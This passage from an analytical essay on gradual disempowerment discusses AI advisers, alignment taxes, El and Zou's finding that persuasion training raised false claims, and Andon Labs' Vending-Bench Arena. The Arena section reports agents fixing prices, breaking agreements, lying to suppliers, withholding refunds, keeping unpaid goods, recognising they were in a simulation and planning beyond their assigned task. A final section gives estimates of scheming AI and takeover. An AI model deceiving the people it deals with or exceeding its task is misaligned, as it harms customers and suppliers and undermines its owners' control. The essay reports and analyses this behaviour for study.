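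Krueger considered this unrealistic. Once AI can simulate a human meeting in seconds, he argued, it will be "organizational suicide" to wait hours or weeks while people make an informed decision. Greenblatt answered that people could let AI make the decisions and still ask it for advice. This seems to answer the objection about speed, since a board that asked AI once a month whether it was losing control would hardly slow the company down. But the board would also have to act on the answer, which might mean giving up a profitable arrangement that its rivals kept.

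The adviser might also answer to someone other than its user. Kulveit imagines an AI that tells its user that people are losing power and that the government needs massive reform. It then offers mental health tips instead of helping, because the advice could break the law and the AI's overseers are aligned with the government. Greenblatt's reply applies better to people who already run governments and companies than to ordinary citizens, who would probably have to use whatever adviser a company sold them.

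One remedy is to let people choose who aligns their AI, as Greenblatt proposed in *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)* (2025). Developers would have to give outside firms deep access to their models, including the tools for further training, so the firms could adapt the models to their customers' interests. Developers could do this without publishing the models, which would avoid the possible dangers of publication. A citizen could then hire an AI adviser that didn't favour the developer, but would still need some power to act on its advice.

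People also ignore good advice. Another participant suggested a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", under which AI that satisfies people's preferences can't make them wiser than they want to be. Hugo Chávez, the former president of Venezuela, imposed price controls even though he could have consulted the best economists in the world, who would have warned him against them. An excellent AI adviser might not have changed his decision.

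A reply in the LessWrong debate used an argument from Christiano to suggest that people would lose influence only once by ignoring advice. In Christiano's example, misaligned AI starts with 1% of the world's resources and uses all of it to influence the future. People use only a tenth of theirs for this, so the AI ends up with about 10% of the influence. Similarly, if only 1% of people listened to their advisers, human influence might fall a hundredfold without disappearing. This would be better than extinction, but the other 99% of people would have lost their influence, much as they would if power passed to AI's owners.

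### Whether smarter parties would cooperate better

Even if everyone had a loyal AI adviser and listened to it, they might be unable to agree. Duvenaud and his co-authors claim that fully aligned personal AI wouldn't necessarily solve such problems. Duvenaud isn't certain, and says his answer depends on whether collective problems get easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter together.

He gives the example of several small states in an arms race, each represented by an AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to the race, or they might compete to make binding threats first, which could prevent a settlement. The less sophisticated diplomats might also refuse a complicated deal because they feared their side would eventually lose its power as a result.

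The two bakeries on one street show why greater intelligence could make agreements either easier or harder to keep. A bakery that broke their agreement by secretly opening on Sundays would earn $1,200 a week instead of $1,000 until the other found out and opened too, after which each would earn $800. If each bakery values next week's income 5% less than this week's, cheating doesn't pay as long as the other discovers it within 13 weeks, but the agreement collapses if discovery takes 14 weeks or more. A country might be able to hide a data centre, though a bakery can't hide that it is open. AI would shorten the delay before discovery if it were good at inspection, and lengthen it if it were good at concealment.

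In Duvenaud's other analogy, monkeys live in a valuable forest next to a city. Some of them have human representatives who sincerely defend their interests. But the representatives can't always take part in the city's business as freely as other people, so they become a small and weak group. Companies keep bidding for the land, and the government keeps taxing it. Even monkeys with savings in an index fund eventually have to sell, and then run out of money for rent.

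The monkeys lose because their representatives always earn less by serving them, which is equivalent to a permanent alignment tax. If the representatives could earn as much as everyone else in the city, the monkeys' savings might keep up with the rents. People would also start in a stronger position than the monkeys because they own the city as well as the forest. The analogy is therefore more useful for explaining Duvenaud's fear than for showing that it is justified.

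### What it costs to keep people alive

B's AI also has to spend something on its people, which A's AI might not. The world's income is roughly $115 trillion a year, so the 1% Greenblatt allowed for feeding everybody is about 40 cents per person per day, which would buy very little food in most countries. Even if the true figure is 5%, it would fall to 0.5% once the economy had grown tenfold, provided food didn't become more expensive.

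A participant in the debate answered that the energy and land that support one person could support AI doing far more valuable work. Keeping people alive might therefore be expensive during a transition, even if it later became trivial. Greenblatt replied that the food already exists, and that turning it into power for AI would be harder than getting the power elsewhere. This is true of food already in storage, but after the next harvest a landowner can put solar panels on a field instead of replanting it.

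The same participant thought that keeping everyone as comfortable as they are now would take about all of today's income. If so, it would take 10% of income after tenfold growth. Suppose that B starts paying at that point, that its economy would otherwise double every year, and that its growth falls in proportion to the share of income it pays out. If B keeps people at today's standard of living, the payments shrink as a share of its income, and its economy ends up about 14% smaller than that of a rival that pays nothing. If B instead always gives people 10% of its income, its economy is half the size of its rival's after ten years. Supporting people at a fixed standard is therefore much like a one-time alignment tax, while giving them a constant share of growing wealth is like a permanent one.

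This should reassure people who mainly fear starvation. It is less reassuring to people who want to keep sharing in economic growth, and hardly reassuring at all if a rival about 16% larger can conquer B.

### Training AI to win over an audience

If competition makes AI behave worse, the alignment tax will be harder to bear. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether training AI to win over an audience makes it less honest. They used two small language models, Qwen and Llama, on three tasks: selling products, campaigning for political candidates and writing social media posts about the news. In the sales task, a model wrote competing pitches for each of 1,024 products from Amazon. Another AI model played 20 customers, who commented on the pitches and chose the one they preferred.

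El and Zou then trained the model on the pitches that most customers had chosen. In a second version of the experiment, they also trained it to predict the customers' comments. They told the models to stay truthful throughout. Afterwards they tested them on new material and used GPT-4o to look for harmful content. In the second version, the models won more often against their untrained selves, and the share of messages with false or misleading claims changed as follows:

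| Task and model | Win rate above 50% | False claims before | False claims after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 points | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 points | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 points | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 points | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 points | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 points | 1.7% | 4.8% |

El and Zou also measured populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour. Harmful content increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and measure. The exception was Llama's posts about the news, which became more accurate.

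Some of the large percentage increases are small in absolute terms. The best-known result, a 188.6% rise in disinformation, is Qwen's increase from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts. The paper's summary also combines results from different models, pairing Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increase in election disinformation. And Qwen made more false claims about products while becoming hardly any better at selling them, so a rise in false claims did not always come with much gain in performance.

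Training also made the sales pitches more persuasive to people. When El and Zou showed human participants pitches from Llama before and after training, the participants preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56%. But nobody in the experiment received a product. One trained model described a watch case as silicone although the product description didn't mention the material. A real buyer could return the case, leave a bad review or complain to a regulator, and any of these might make the lie unprofitable.

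The experiment is good evidence that rewarding persuasion can erode honesty, as Christiano warned. It is weaker evidence about competition between firms, because the training rewarded a model for whichever of its own messages the audience preferred. Firms with repeat customers might learn something quite different.

### AI agents running rival businesses

The start-up Andon Labs has tested more capable models in a market with repeated dealings. Its *Vending-Bench 2* gives each model a simulated vending machine business to run for a year and ranks the models by their final bank balance. In another version, the Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can write to, trade with and pay one another.

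In July 2026 the competitors were Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. Inc. Russia reports that Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15 for drinks that cost $1.50 a bottle. When the others agreed, Sol charged $2.14. Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight, so it also lowered its price to $2.14. Sol then asked the simulated management to punish Opus, but the management accepted complaints without ever acting on them. Opus proposed or joined price cartels in all six runs. It broke 11 agreements, while Sol broke two and Kimi one. Opus also made up cheaper offers to get better prices from suppliers.

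Opus broke the most agreements, but TechFeed reports that in one July round it finished with about $7,000, behind Sol with about $7,400 and ahead of Kimi with about $3,200.

Other rounds also give a mixed answer on whether bad conduct pays:

- In February, according to Futurism, Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel to fix prices.
- In April, GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 with honest tactics, while Opus lied to suppliers and refused refunds. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) attributes this account to Sam Altman, whose company makes GPT-5.5.
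- In May, Opus 4.8 behaved better than earlier versions but earned less, as Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports. It still joined some price cartels.
- In June, the newer Claude Fable 5 went back to deceiving suppliers. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* also describes its plan to make a competitor depend on it for supplies, so that it could dictate the competitor's prices.
- In September, GPT-6 Sol won three of four games against Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports no collusion, but all three models deceived suppliers, and Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for.

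Opus 4.8's lower earnings look like an alignment tax, but they may not be due to its better conduct, because two versions of a model differ in many ways. Selection of the kind Hendrycks describes would favour dishonest systems if they reliably earned more, but these few rounds don't establish that they do.

The results also don't show that competition causes the misconduct. Opus 5 ignored customers who were owed refunds even when it ran a machine with no rivals, so an instruction to make money may be enough to cause it. Researchers could test this by giving the same model the same task with and without competitors and counting the same kinds of misconduct in each case. The models also recognized that they were in a simulation, and Inc. Russia reports that the researchers who ran the test see it as a source of individual observations rather than a firm basis for comparing models. Lukas Petersson,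 a co-founder of Andon Labs, still takes the results seriously because nobody has shown that current models can reliably distinguish a game from real life.

Most of the misconduct made money for the owner by harming suppliers, customers and rivals. This shows why alignment with an owner can be bad for everyone else, but not that owners would lose control. Opus 5 came closer to a loss of control when it planned a second vending machine, although its task was to run only one. The broken price agreements are also relevant to Duvenaud's question, because the models readily proposed cooperation but broke their promises when nobody enforced them. In this case the broken promises benefited customers, who paid a little less for water.

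Losing money may also make AI agents behave worse. In *Claude Coke*, Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues (2026) simulated small businesses run by AI, many of which went bankrupt. They conclude that pressure to recover losses can change which tools an agent uses, and that the available alternatives are often harmful. Since competition regularly pushes firms into losses, it could make AI behave worse without any further training.

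### How likely researchers think the outcomes are

Researchers have published few probabilities for these outcomes, and they define the outcomes differently. In 2021 Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett published a survey in which researchers in AI safety and governance assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and estimated how likely various scenarios were to have been the cause. One scenario was the gradual loss of control in the first part of Christiano's *What failure looks like*. The researchers disagreed considerably about which scenario was most likely, and most were very unsure of their own estimates. Because the survey question assumed a catastrophe, the answers don't show how likely the researchers thought one was.

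Critch's 2024 estimate of 50% is for a gradual handover of control that ends in human extinction. A participant in the 2025 LessWrong debate gave a chance of around 40% to a broader set of outcomes: gradual disempowerment or "extreme power concentration and loss of democracy". Most of these outcomes could leave some people firmly in control. The same participant gave a 20% chance to a direct takeover by scheming AI, or about 10% after precautions.

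Another participant was more sceptical about a complete loss of human control, but estimated a 20% chance that AI able to replace people would scheme against them. The same participant added a 10% chance that AI would lie egregiously for other reasons, even if its developers made some effort to prevent it. Both estimates are of how AI might behave, not of the chance that people would lose control as a result.

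Davidson guesses that extreme power concentration is about ten times more likely than aligned AI disempowering everyone. This is compatible with the 40% estimate because it gives only the relative likelihood of the two outcomes. If they made up the whole 40%, power concentration would account for about 36% and aligned AI disempowering everyone for about 4%.
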